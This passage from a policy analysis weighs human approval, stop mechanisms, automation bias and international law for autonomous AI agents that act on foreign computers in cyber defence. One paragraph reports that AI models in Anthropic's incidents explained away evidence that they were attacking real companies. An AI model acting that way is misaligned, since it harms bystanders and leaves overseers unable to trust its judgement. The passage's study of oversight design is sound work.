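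The measurements support only part of this. *M-Trends 2026*, from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, reports the most striking one (Kutscher, 2026). The median time between one criminal group breaking in and another taking over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. But this doesn't show anyone making fast decisions, because the first group now often installs the second group's malware during the break-in. The pattern appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

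Across all its investigations, Mandiant found that intruders had spent a median of 14 days inside a network before anyone noticed them. In espionage cases, the median was 122 days. If a ministry finds a spy after four months, taking a few hours to decide whether to act on a foreign server adds little to the delay.

In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, dismisses talk of new "machine speed" attacks as marketing. In 2003 the SQL Slammer worm, which used no AI, doubled the number of infected computers every 8.5 seconds and reached almost every vulnerable one in under ten minutes. Hutchins argues that well-known preventive measures stop even the fastest attacks. But those measures don't always arrive in time. Kutscher estimates that attackers now exploit a software flaw, on average, seven days before the software's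 maker releases a fix.

The Slammer worm is also evidence for automatic defence, since no officer could have kept up with it in 2003, but it is much weaker evidence for automatic action on other people's computers.

### Blocking at home and acting abroad

Breakout time measures how quickly an intruder moves inside the victim's network, so it shows how quickly the ministry must isolate a machine or block an address on its own network. Software can do either alone. If the block is a mistake, the ministry can lift it in seconds. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* points out that many firewalls already filter incoming traffic automatically, and that international law does not prevent this.

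Once the block is in place, the 400 routers can no longer reach the ministry from those addresses, so cleaning them becomes less urgent, and it is still harder to undo than a firewall rule. The Australian paper treats automatic "hack-backs" as especially difficult because the software would have to make complex legal and factual assessments, some based on non-technical information. For example, network traffic would not show that the country hosting the server is about to arrest the attacker.

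Governments have taken a long time to prepare action on other people's computers. In August 2026, CrowdStrike and law enforcement agencies disrupted Sality, a botnet that had run for 23 years. The effort took a decade, Nicole reports. In April 2026, the Justice Department announced that the FBI had expelled Russian military intelligence from TP-Link routers in the United States. The hijacking campaign dated from at least 2024. Faster action might have spared some victims, but even a full day of human review would be a very small part of such delays.

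Action outside the ministry's network is sometimes urgent. The attacker might be flooding the ministry's internet line, which a firewall at the ministry's end can't stop, or using the server to erase a hospital's records. An internet provider can filter the flood upstream without anyone breaking into a router. Disabling the server may be the only quick way to protect the hospital's records, but that requires one decision about one machine rather than 400.

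### Approving 400 routers

Suppose an officer needs three minutes per router to check the evidence of infection, the model and the likely owner. One officer would need 20 hours to check 400 routers. Ten officers could finish in two hours, but it would take 42 to finish within the average breakout time of 29 minutes. At 20 seconds per router, the time Israeli operators often spent on each Lavender target, one officer would finish in about two hours and 13 minutes but could hardly check anything.

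The attacker might finish before the single officer has reviewed every router. *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes an intruder whose agents did weeks of work in less than half the time that review would take. Approving the clean-up of each router separately is therefore too slow if the work is urgent, but feasible if a block has already given the ministry a day.

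Other forms of approval save time by changing what the officer decides. The table assumes that each of the larger decisions takes an hour.

| What the officer approves | Time needed during the attack | What the officer decides | What the software decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each router | 20 hours | Whether to enter this device | How to carry out the clean-up |
| The whole class of routers | 1 hour | Whether one procedure is safe and justified for every router of this kind | Which devices belong to the class |
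| Only the server | 1 hour | Whether to disable this machine, given who else uses it | How to disable it |
| Set conditions, in advance | None | What kind of future attack justifies which response | Whether an attack meets the conditions, and which devices to act on |

The FBI's TP-Link operation resembles approval for a class. As with the KV Botnet, the Bureau tested its commands on the affected models, obtained a court's authorisation and left owners able to undo the changes. The commands collected evidence, removed the Russian servers from the routers' settings and closed the intruders' way in. The Justice Department (2024) announced another operation against Russian military intelligence, which neutralised a network of hundreds of routers, about the size of the example's.

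A judge can assess such an operation without studying every router, because similar devices receive the same tested commands. The ministry's 400 routers are more varied, and no single court has authority in all 12 countries. If 360 of the routers are tested models whose providers have confirmed the hostile traffic, an officer could approve those as a class in an hour and spend three minutes on each of the other 40, so the whole review would take three hours.

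Limiting approval to the server avoids most of the intrusions. In 2022, US authorities removed malware from the devices that controlled a Russian botnet called Cyclops Blink. According to the Justice Department, this cut Russian military intelligence off from thousands of infected machines worldwide, although the owners still had to repair their own devices. An officer who has only one server to consider can spend the hour finding out what else it does, which is the information needed in the hospital case.

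This approach fails if the attacker has a spare server or doesn't need a server at all. Computers infected with Sality passed commands directly to each other, the Justice Department explains, so there was no single machine to disable. The operation against Sality instead cut more than 15,000 infected machines off from the criminals' command channel, according to CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026). Afterwards, the security group Shadowserver was still working with internet providers to identify those machines and alert their owners, The Record reports.

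An officer giving approval in advance might sign an order that lets the agent clean a router only if the provider confirms the hostile traffic, the router model has passed tests and the total stays below 400 routers. The Australian Army Research Centre's paper describes autonomy as a form of control that people exercise before they activate the software. That is persuasive for conditions a program can check, such as a model number, but less so if the order tells the agent to act only when the response is "proportionate", because the officer then leaves that judgement to the software.

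### Missile defence as a precedent

Militaries already let some weapons fire faster than people can approve each shot. The US directive exempts certain supervised defences from senior review. The Army's Patriot air and missile defence system shows how supervision works. It fires only with an operator's approval in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless the operator stops it. Drawing on more than 35 years of experience with Patriot as an Army engineering psychologist, Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, considers ballistic missile engagements too complex and too short for an operator to take part in each step.

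The missile defence precedent fits blocking much better than it fits an external response. Missile defences intercept an incoming threat, and people may die if the crew hesitates. An external response would act on hijacked routers in strangers' homes and offices, which will still be there if the ministry waits an hour.

Even missile defence, where the case for automatic action is strong, has gone badly wrong. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, eight successfully and the ninth probably so, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee. But US units also fired on two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. These two mistakes made up 18% of the 11 engagements counted in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007).

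In the first case, the system misidentified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radar missile. The battery was working on its own because vital parts of its communications equipment had not yet arrived in the region. Its newly trained operators destroyed the jet from 25 kilometres away, according to FlightGlobal.

Commanders then had batteries keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. Hawley writes that the commanders apparently wanted a second look before each engagement.

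That precaution failed in the second case. Radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its interceptor found no ballistic missile and hit a US Navy F-18. An officer who approves a step in a cyber response without knowing what the agent will do next could also start an attack unintentionally.

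The Defense Science Board found that the Patriot missile system's operating protocol was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. This protocol suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq there were some 41,000 coalition flights and only nine missile engagements, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each engagement. An agent that searches the internet for infected routers also encounters far more uninfected devices than infected ones.

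Besides trust in the software, the Board blamed equipment for identifying friendly aircraft, which performed very poorly, and weak links between air defence units. Hawley reports that earlier tests had revealed errors in how Patriot classified objects, but that developers didn't fully correct them and operators' training didn't cover them. *Machine Failing* (2024) likewise traces the shootdowns to flaws in how the military buys and develops software. None of these explanations suggests that a more attentive operator would have been enough to prevent the shootdowns.

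### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system, even when other evidence contradicts it. Hawley found it among Patriot crews, whose organisation encouraged "trusting the system without question".

Experiments suggest that automation bias depends partly on what people know. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, some with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little more relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If officers respond the same way, a short introductory course on the agent could make them trust it too much.

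Better training may reduce automation bias. In May 2025, researchers ran a survey experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared the results with those of 702 members of the public in nine countries. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who presented the 2023 directive to reporters, told Defense One (2026) that the study suggests training could have this effect, but that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the average military. The comparison also can't separate the effect of training from other differences between cadets and civilians.

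Both experiments used survey tasks in which nobody could be hurt, and neither involved cyber operations. They are better evidence that the bias exists and varies than of how often an officer would wrongly approve the 300th router at four in the morning. The Patriot shootdowns had real consequences, but two cases are too few to estimate a rate.

### When approval becomes a formality

Human approval is a formality if the same thing would have happened without it. Lack of time is one cause, but even an officer with plenty of time has no basis for disagreeing with the agent if its own summary is the only evidence.

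The agent may also have narrowed the options before the officer sees them. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes this from classic automation bias, in which a commander sees the alternatives but gives them too little weight. An agent that submits a list of 400 routers to clean has already left out the options of asking the providers for help or only keeping the block in place. The officer can delete entries from the list without considering either option.

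Some filtering is unavoidable. CrowdStrike's threat hunters identify more than 14 million leads a day but send customers only about 36,000 alerts a year, according to ASIS International. That is roughly one alert for every 140,000 leads, so the people who receive the alerts depend heavily on how others and their software sorted the leads.

Commanders also have to accept it when officers refuse approval. Hawley recalls that air defence officials thought "positive human control" required little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". If the ministry praises officers for fast responses and questions them about every delay, they will soon learn to approve.

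The ministry can test its reviews by planting routers it knows are clean on the officer's list. If the officer removes only two of 20 planted routers, the review catches about 10% of mistakes. The officer would then miss about seven of the eight routers that were on the original list by mistake. The Army took a related step after 2003 by teaching Patriot trainees to question the system's classifications, although Hawley judged in 2017 that training times were still too short.

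### Stopping code on other people's computers

A stop command is most useful while the agent runs on the ministry's own machines and still has work to do. At one router every three seconds, the agent would clean all 400 in 20 minutes. If an officer took two minutes to notice a fault and press the stop button, the agent would enter another 40 routers in that time. A compulsory pause after each small batch protects the owners better, because it doesn't depend on how quickly the officer reacts.

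Patriot's operators can abort a missile in flight, but the command can't recall anything a router has already received. The router may delete a file within a fraction of a second of getting the instruction.

If the agent leaves code running on someone else's machine, the order to stop has to reach that machine. Stuxnet's developers could send it instructions through control servers, but the computers at Natanz were not connected to an outside network. The code therefore carried everything it needed and worked on its own, according to the Australian Army Research Centre's paper.

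WannaCry had a kill switch that worked only in part. Each copy tried to contact a particular web address and did not encrypt the computer's files if it got an answer. Hutchins registered the address, which stopped the encryption. He writes on MalwareTech that the worm kept spreading and still attacks computers across the internet. To stop an operation, developers have to identify everything their code does and make sure the stop command ends all of it.

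A safer design would let the code run only while it keeps receiving fresh permission, for example every five minutes. If the connection failed, the code would shut itself down. This is the kind of automatic intervention that Roff and Moyes would accept. But stopping at the wrong moment can also do damage. If the code stops halfway through replacing a router's software, the router may never start again. Developers would have to decide in advance where the code can safely stop, and protect the permission signal so that an attacker could not forge it.

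### Who answers for an approval given in advance

Horowitz and Scharre describe a possible "accountability gap", in which an autonomous weapon malfunctions and hits the wrong targets, and nobody is held responsible because no person chose them. Approval in advance could create such a gap. The officer who signed the order can say its conditions were sound, the developers can say they built what it required, and the officer on duty can say the agent acted before anyone could look.

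The Patriot case shows the opposite danger, that blame falls on whoever was closest to the event. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, because that officer did not abort the missile after launch. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted because the board was judging with hindsight and the crews had done what they were trained to do. He traced the failures to decisions that developers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

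The Australian paper treats the agent as a tool, which keeps people responsible but doesn't identify which people. A fair division of responsibility depends on what each person could have known and changed. In the earlier case, the agent deleted an internet provider's maintenance tool from 3,000 routers because the tool resembled the malware. If the testers warned about such errors and the commander signed the order anyway, the commander should answer for the damage. If the testers never tried the agent on harmless software that resembles malware, responsibility falls on them and on the official who accepted their results. The duty officer should answer only for failures they could have avoided, such as ignoring the provider's phone call while the agent carried on.

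The owners of the routers also need to know who is responsible. In the TP-Link operation, the Justice Department publicly named the offices in charge. A ministry that acts in secret can still discipline its own officers, but a dentist whose router has stopped working would not know whom to ask.

An order given in advance can meet Horowitz and Scharre's requirement of an informed, conscious decision, provided the commander understood at the time what the agent would do under it. That understanding goes out of date when, for example, manufacturers update their routers or a hospital moves its records onto a server that used to host nothing important. The order should therefore have an expiry date, so that someone has to reconsider it. It should also lapse when the commander leaves the post, until a successor has examined and signed it. Otherwise the agent would be acting on the judgement of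 someone who no longer has the authority to call it off.

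## Whether existing law is enough, and what a new rule could look like

The five conditions measure human control, but in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020), the law professor Eric Talbot Jensen calls the fixation on human control an error. He would instead ask whether a system, including an autonomous cyber capability, can select and attack targets in compliance with the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law (IHL). If it can, he thinks it doesn't matter who or what made the decision.

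### The case against a control test

Jensen's main evidence is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which Roff and Moyes also used as the basis for demanding human judgement in every attack. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose methods that minimise harm to civilians, and refrain from attacking if the expected harm would be excessive. They must cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. Jensen reads these duties as requiring an analysis, but not requiring a person to carry it out.

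Article 57 does refer to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which sounds like people. Jensen agrees, but counts many people among them, including the commanders who send a weapon into battle and the officials who reviewed and approved it. Jensen borrows an example from the researcher Merel Ekelhof to show that responsibility is already spread out. An F-16 pilot in bad weather drops a bomb on a target the pilot can't see. A targeting cell with a lawyer has checked the target, and the aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bomb. The pilot gathers no intelligence and does no legal analysis, yet few people would call the attack uncontrolled.

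The resulting standard is the "best application possible" of the law, rather than the best that is humanly possible. Suppose the ministry in the invented example is at war, and tests show that its officers wrongly approve 5 of every 100 servers while the agent wrongly selects 2. On Jensen's view, a rule reserving the decision for officers would then protect civilians less well.

Such a test is hard to score. Jensen quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who points out that a system learns from precise labels, while terms such as "proportionality" are vague, perhaps deliberately. Testers can establish whether a server belonged to the enemy. But if experienced lawyers disagree about whether shutting down a server shared with a hospital was proportionate, testers have no agreed answer to mark the agent against. Jensen treats this as a possible technical limitation, not a legal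 bar, and relies on weapons reviews to keep unfit systems out of use, but concedes that states don't always carry out these reviews strictly.

Jensen's test also brings back much of what it was meant to replace. Reviewers can't certify that an agent will comply unless they can foresee its effects, and their results hold only if the agent stays within the conditions they tested. Jensen also requires every autonomous system to be able to cancel or suspend an attack, based on evidence from outside or from its own sensors. The test therefore keeps foreseeable effects, information, limits, intervention and responsibility as means of complying with the law, but drops the requirement that a person decide on each attack.

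The Australian Army Research Centre's paper supports part of this argument for operations in peacetime. It treats autonomous cyber capabilities as tools, so the state that uses one is responsible for what happens, even if the harm came from a programming error or an unforeseen interaction with another system. The ministry would therefore be responsible for a crashed router even if nobody had told the agent to crash it.

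But responsibility after the event depends on someone noticing the operation. The owners of the 400 routers may never learn that a foreign government entered their devices, and their governments may not either. A rule based only on results works poorly when victims can't tell who caused the harm. Duties such as testing and record-keeping apply before the operation, so they don't depend on a victim finding out.

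### The case for human judgement

Marta Stroppa, writing for NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, makes the opposing argument in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations*, which examines how a state may respond to a hostile operation outside armed conflict. Stroppa concludes that current software can't reliably tell whether an operation breaches international law, whether a state is responsible for it, or how strong a response is necessary and proportionate. Stroppa therefore argues that people should keep some control over those decisions.

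Stroppa allows for autonomous *retorsion*, an unfriendly act that breaks no international obligation. For example, if the ministry's agent blocked all traffic from another government's networks by mistake, it would cause offence and inconvenience but would probably not be unlawful.

The ICRC applies a similar requirement to armed conflict. In a 2019 statement that Jensen quotes, it says that AI used in attacks, explicitly including "cyber-weapon systems", must be designed and used so that combatants can make the judgements the law requires. Germany and Greece have also said that the law requires some human control over selecting and engaging targets. Jensen replies that states as a whole have not accepted such a requirement. That was correct in 2020 and is still correct after the US objections in Geneva this year.

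Stroppa and Jensen disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both ask whether software can comply with the law. Jensen says nothing in the law rules it out, while Stroppa says software can't do it yet. Stroppa also makes the stronger claim that qualitative assessments "cannot be encoded" in a program. That claim is less convincing now, because it fits software that follows written rules, whereas an agent built on a language model can read a diplomatic cable or a legal opinion and reason about it without anyone having reduced "proportionate" to a formula.

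It is unclear whether an AI agent reasons well enough to judge a foreign government's guilt. In Anthropic's incidents, models had evidence that they were attacking real companies and explained it away. An agent that makes this mistake about its own surroundings could also make it when judging a government. For now, this record of errors is a better reason to keep people in the decision than a belief that machines can never weigh such things.

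### Sovereignty and intervention in peacetime

If the ministry's country is at peace, IHL doesn't apply to the agent, so neither does Jensen's test. The general rules between states apply instead, which depend mostly on what the operation does in another country.

States disagree about when a remote operation violates sovereignty, which is a state's authority over its own territory. The Australian Army Research Centre sets out the main positions. France and Iran suggest any unauthorised penetration of their systems is a violation, while New Zealand says not every intrusion is. The United Kingdom doesn't accept sovereignty as a separate rule that a cyber operation can break, so it would object only to force or coercive intervention. Most states treat sovereignty as a rule, and most of those agree that physical damage, harm to people or disruption of government functions breaks it.

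A careful clean-up that only deletes malware could therefore be a violation on the French view, would probably not be one on New Zealand's, and would be lawful on the British one. If the clean-up crashes a router in a tax office and stops the office's work, many more states would see a violation. The ministry's intentions make no difference to this rule, so an accidental crash counts too.

Just tracing the attack is legally safer. Few states would call it a violation if the agent looked inside a router solely to find the server behind it, because international law mostly does not regulate peacetime espionage.

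The ban on intervention is narrower. It prohibits coercion over matters that a state may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy, and it does require intent. Deleting malware from a dentist's router coerces no government. Disabling the attacker's server normally wouldn't either, but it might if the ministry's real aim was to force the other government to change its trade policy. To establish that aim, an investigator would have to look at why officials deployed the agent, because the code wouldn't show it.

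### Countermeasures and the wrong country

If an operation does violate sovereignty, the ministry may try to justify it as a countermeasure. This is an otherwise unlawful act that a state may take to make another state stop breaching international law or repair the damage. Countermeasures may not involve force or be meant as punishment, as a paper from the Hoover Institution explains.

A countermeasure is lawful only against the state responsible for the breach. Suppose another government's intelligence service is behind the attack in the example. The 400 routers are in 12 countries that have done nothing wrong, and the attacker rents the server in another country. The ministry may have a valid claim against the attacker's government, but that doesn't excuse violating the other countries' sovereignty. An agent that correctly identifies the attacker could still act unlawfully because of where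 the machines are.

Consent would solve the problem. If four of the 12 governments agreed to the clean-up, officers could confine the agent to routers in those countries. A host government might also have breached its own legal obligations. Dias (2024), in *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace*, notes that states can have duties to prevent attacks by groups over which they have influence. But officers couldn't tell from router traffic whether a government knew about the routers and failed to act. They would need evidence of the government's own conduct.

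The plea of necessity, another legal excuse, doesn't require the host country to have broken the law. But the ministry would have to show that an essential interest was in grave and imminent danger and that there was no other way to protect it. That is hard to show once the firewall has blocked the 400 addresses.

The table assumes that the machine is in the responsible state's territory and goes through the other conditions.

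| Condition | What software can contribute | Does it need a human judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| A prior breach by a state | Evidence of the intrusion and its effects | Yes, on which obligation the state broke |
| Attribution to that state | Technical traces, such as addresses and reused code | Yes, on who directed the people behind the machine |
| A call to stop, notice and an offer to negotiate | A prepared message | Yes, on whether urgency excuses any of these steps |
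| Proportionality | Estimates of machines affected and time offline | Yes, on the injury and the rights at stake |
| Reversibility, as far as possible | A choice of temporary actions tested in advance | Partly, because people may suffer lasting harm |
| An end once the state complies | Detection that the attack has stopped | Partly, because a pause may not mean compliance |

Attribution is the hardest of these to automate. According to *Sovereignty, Intervention, and Autonomous Cyber Capabilities*, an operation is attributable to a state if one of its organs, such as an intelligence agency, carried it out, or if a private group acted on its instructions or under its direction or control. Serial numbers and network addresses can identify a computer, but not the chain of command behind the person using it.

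Dias describes a real case in which this mattered. From April to June 2022, ransomware attacks by two criminal groups based in Russia crippled Costa Rica's customs system and payroll services and kept health workers from accessing patients' records. Costa Rica could have taken countermeasures, perhaps including disabling the servers used in the attacks, but only if a state had directed the groups or had wrongfully failed to stop them. An agent could have detected the encryption within seconds and still have had no basis for deciding whether either condition was met.

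The rules on notice allow for a fast response. Normally the injured state must call on the responsible state to comply, and must also announce the countermeasure and offer to negotiate. The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, which largely reflect customary law, allow urgent countermeasures without the announcement and the offer. Some lawyers also question whether the call to comply is necessary when an attack is urgent. Dias considers the existing rules flexible enough for covert and rapid responses to cyberattacks. If Dias is right, governments can't easily argue that the law forces them to choose between obeying it and defending themselves. But that wouldn't mean an agent can judge when a case is urgent.

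Governments have misjudged proportionality even with years to prepare. In 1997 the International Court of Justice held that Czechoslovakia's diversion of the Danube, in response to Hungary's breach of a treaty, was disproportionate and therefore not a lawful countermeasure. A state takes countermeasures at its own risk, and a mistake makes them unlawful, which would include a mistake by the ministry's agent.

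These conditions also restrict what an officer can approve in advance. An order signed before any attack can't rest on a finding that a state has committed a breach, because no breach has happened. But if officials have already attributed a continuing campaign to a particular government, they could do most of the legal work once. The agent could then disable servers in that government's territory as the campaign starts using them, within set limits on how many it disables and for how long. This keeps the human judgement and much of the speed. Its weakness is that another attacker could copy the campaign's tools and methods to trick the agent into striking a government that had no part in the new attack.

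Self-defence, a separate justification, can permit force, but only after an "armed attack", a UN Charter term that most states reserve for the gravest uses of force. Stroppa found that no state or international organisation had publicly classified a cyber operation as an armed attack, so few responses to cyber operations are likely to qualify as self-defence.

### When a cyber operation is an "attack" in war

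During an armed conflict, "attack" has a different meaning. IHL defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, and the strictest duties, including most of Article 57, apply only to them. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a non-binding study of cyber operations by international law experts, counts a cyber operation as an attack if one could reasonably expect it to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects.

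The dispute is about what counts as damage when a machine stops working but nothing in it is broken. Most of the manual's experts thought loss of function was damage if someone had to replace physical parts to restore it. Some also included cases where the owner had to reinstall the operating system, and a few thought any loss of usability was enough. States disagree too. Israel requires expected physical damage, while France includes temporary loss of function if the adversary has to act to restore the system. The ICRC regards an operation designed to disable a computer or network as an attack, however the attacker does it.

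If the ministry's agent erases the server's operating system, the ICRC and France would class that as an attack, but Israel probably would not. If the agent takes the server offline for an hour and it then recovers by itself, the operation is harder to class as an attack under the French test, though the ICRC's wording could still cover it. Probably none of them would class deleting malware as an attack if the router keeps working. These answers assume that no harm to people is expected. If the agent's operators expect patients to die when the server goes down, the operation already meets the definition of an attack.

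The narrow reading appeals to defenders of the status quo because it keeps minor disruption out of rules written for bombs. It also creates a large gap, because a government could let software switch off thousands of civilian computers and then argue that, since nothing broke, no attack had taken place and the duty to verify targets did not apply.

Whether an operation counts as an attack matters to both sides of the argument about control. Roff and Moyes require human judgement for each attack, and Jensen tests whether a system can select and attack lawfully, so neither standard clearly applies to an operation that isn't an attack. Article 57 imposes a weaker duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, and Jensen says operators must ensure an autonomous system can exercise such care even outside an attack. That duty would cover a wartime clean-up of civilian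 routers, but it is too general to settle how many router models to test or who should approve the operation.

Existing law therefore limits what the ministry may do to other people's computers. It provides much less guidance on how to build the agent, and it leaves the ministry to decide who makes the judgements listed in the table.

### Four possible rules

Governments could fill this gap in at least four ways. The table's two US options are written as if the invented ministry were the Department of Defense.

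| Rule | Effect on the router clean-up | Effect on disabling the server | Who would have to follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the directive's cyber exemption | Possibly none, if the tool isn't a weapon | Testing and limits, and probably senior review | The US Department of Defense |
| Write a parallel cyber directive | Design duties, and approval by class of device | Design duties, and a person's approval of the target | The US Department of Defense |
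| Include cyber in a CCW instrument | None | Applies if code can be a weapon and the agent can kill | States that accept the instrument |
| Agree a norm in the UN cyber talks | Applies, in peace and war | Applies, in peace and war | All UN members, voluntarily |

#### Deleting the exemption

Deleting the exclusion for cyber operations is the simplest change to draft, and thinking about weapons is already moving away from physical objects. CSIS proposes treating targeting software as a weapon system, partly for accountability, because a definition that covers only the drone or missile leaves out the software where the lethal decision is made. CSIS also expects such software to eventually choose between kinetic and non-kinetic means on its own. Just Security wants the pending update to specify where AI agents that plan and carry out multi-step tasks fit.

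Both proposals suggest that being only software is now a weak reason for leaving something out of the directive. They don't show that the Pentagon is about to extend it to cyber operations, and CSIS mainly wants the US military to adopt autonomy faster.

The main objection is that cyber tools change too fast for senior review. But officials could review the parts that stay the same, such as how the agent confirms a target, obeys its limits and stops, and let developers replace individual techniques within that design. This works for the server but not for the clean-up, which may not involve a weapon at all.

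#### A parallel cyber directive

The Department could avoid the argument about weapons by basing a new directive on where software acts and whether the computer's owner agreed. The directive might cover any software that acts on a computer outside the Department's networks without the owner's permission and without a person approving that action. This would include the clean-up, the attack on the server and even the ten-line script that strikes back at the apparent source of every attack.

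The requirements could then differ with the possible harm. For the clean-up, officials could approve a class of router models after testing and require small batches, an expiry date and a target list enforced outside the agent. For the server, a named officer would need independent evidence of who else uses it, and a government lawyer would first have to settle attribution and the position of the host country. The Australian Army Research Centre suggests technical limits of this kind, including software that erases itself after a set time. It also notes that in 2021 a US national commission on AI recommended a specific policy on AI in cyber operations.

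Opponents could object that attackers would use a published rule to escape. If attackers knew that the agent never disables a server shared with a hospital, they would rent space on one. This is a fair objection to publishing the details of the rule, but a much weaker one to publishing the duties it imposes. The Department could publish the requirement to check for other users and keep the exact thresholds in a classified annex. Some attackers would still hide among civilians, as fighters do in physical wars, but in those cases a person should decide what to do about the server anyway.

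A second layer of approval on top of the president's rules for cyber operations would also take time, but mostly before an attack, because the new directive would mainly govern designs and classes of target. The Department would still write, apply and waive its own rule, largely in secret. Congress could reduce this weakness by requiring notices of cyber operations to disclose whether a person or a program chose the target.

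#### Cyber in a CCW instrument

Negotiators could use the GGE's mandate for 2027 and 2028 to state that code counts as a weapon when it can kill. Any rules they adopt on testing and human judgement would then clearly cover an agent that could open a dam's gates. The agent in the example would be a borderline case, because whether it could cause deaths depends on what else runs on the server. The rules would not cover the router clean-up.

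Delegates can barely agree on drones, and a dispute about cyber operations could make the talks collapse. A single interpretive sentence would be easier to negotiate than a chapter on cyber operations, and without one, governments may apply the same instrument differently to the same software. But the sentence would bring little benefit for most autonomous cyber responses, which happen in peacetime and kill nobody. Supporters of an instrument could reasonably propose the sentence and drop it if it endangered the rest of the text.

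#### A norm in the UN cyber talks

The Global Mechanism suits the subject better because its norms apply in peacetime and don't depend on whether code is a weapon. States could build on the existing norm that they should consider all relevant information when responding to an incident. They could add a norm that, before a state lets software act on computers in another country without permission, a responsible official should set the software's limits and consider who is behind the incident and who else could be affected.

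That wording would let officials approve a tested class of routers in advance, but it would not let an agent disable any server it judged hostile unless an official had already considered the attribution and the likely bystanders. It would also cover simple scripts, which the declarations on military AI largely omit.

Some governments would object that such a norm makes breaking into foreign computers look acceptable as long as an official has approved it. France and Iran, which take the strictest view of sovereignty, would have good reason to worry. Negotiators could add that the norm authorises nothing and leaves existing law unchanged. This would protect the legal position, but governments might still use the norm as political cover.

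A voluntary norm is also easy to ignore, and other states could rarely check whether an official had considered anything. But a government whose citizens' routers had crashed could still use the norm to ask the ministry who set the limits and on what evidence. States can start answering that question before they reach consensus. Dias recommends that they publish clear national positions on countermeasures in cyberspace, and a government could use its position to say which of these judgements it will never leave to software.
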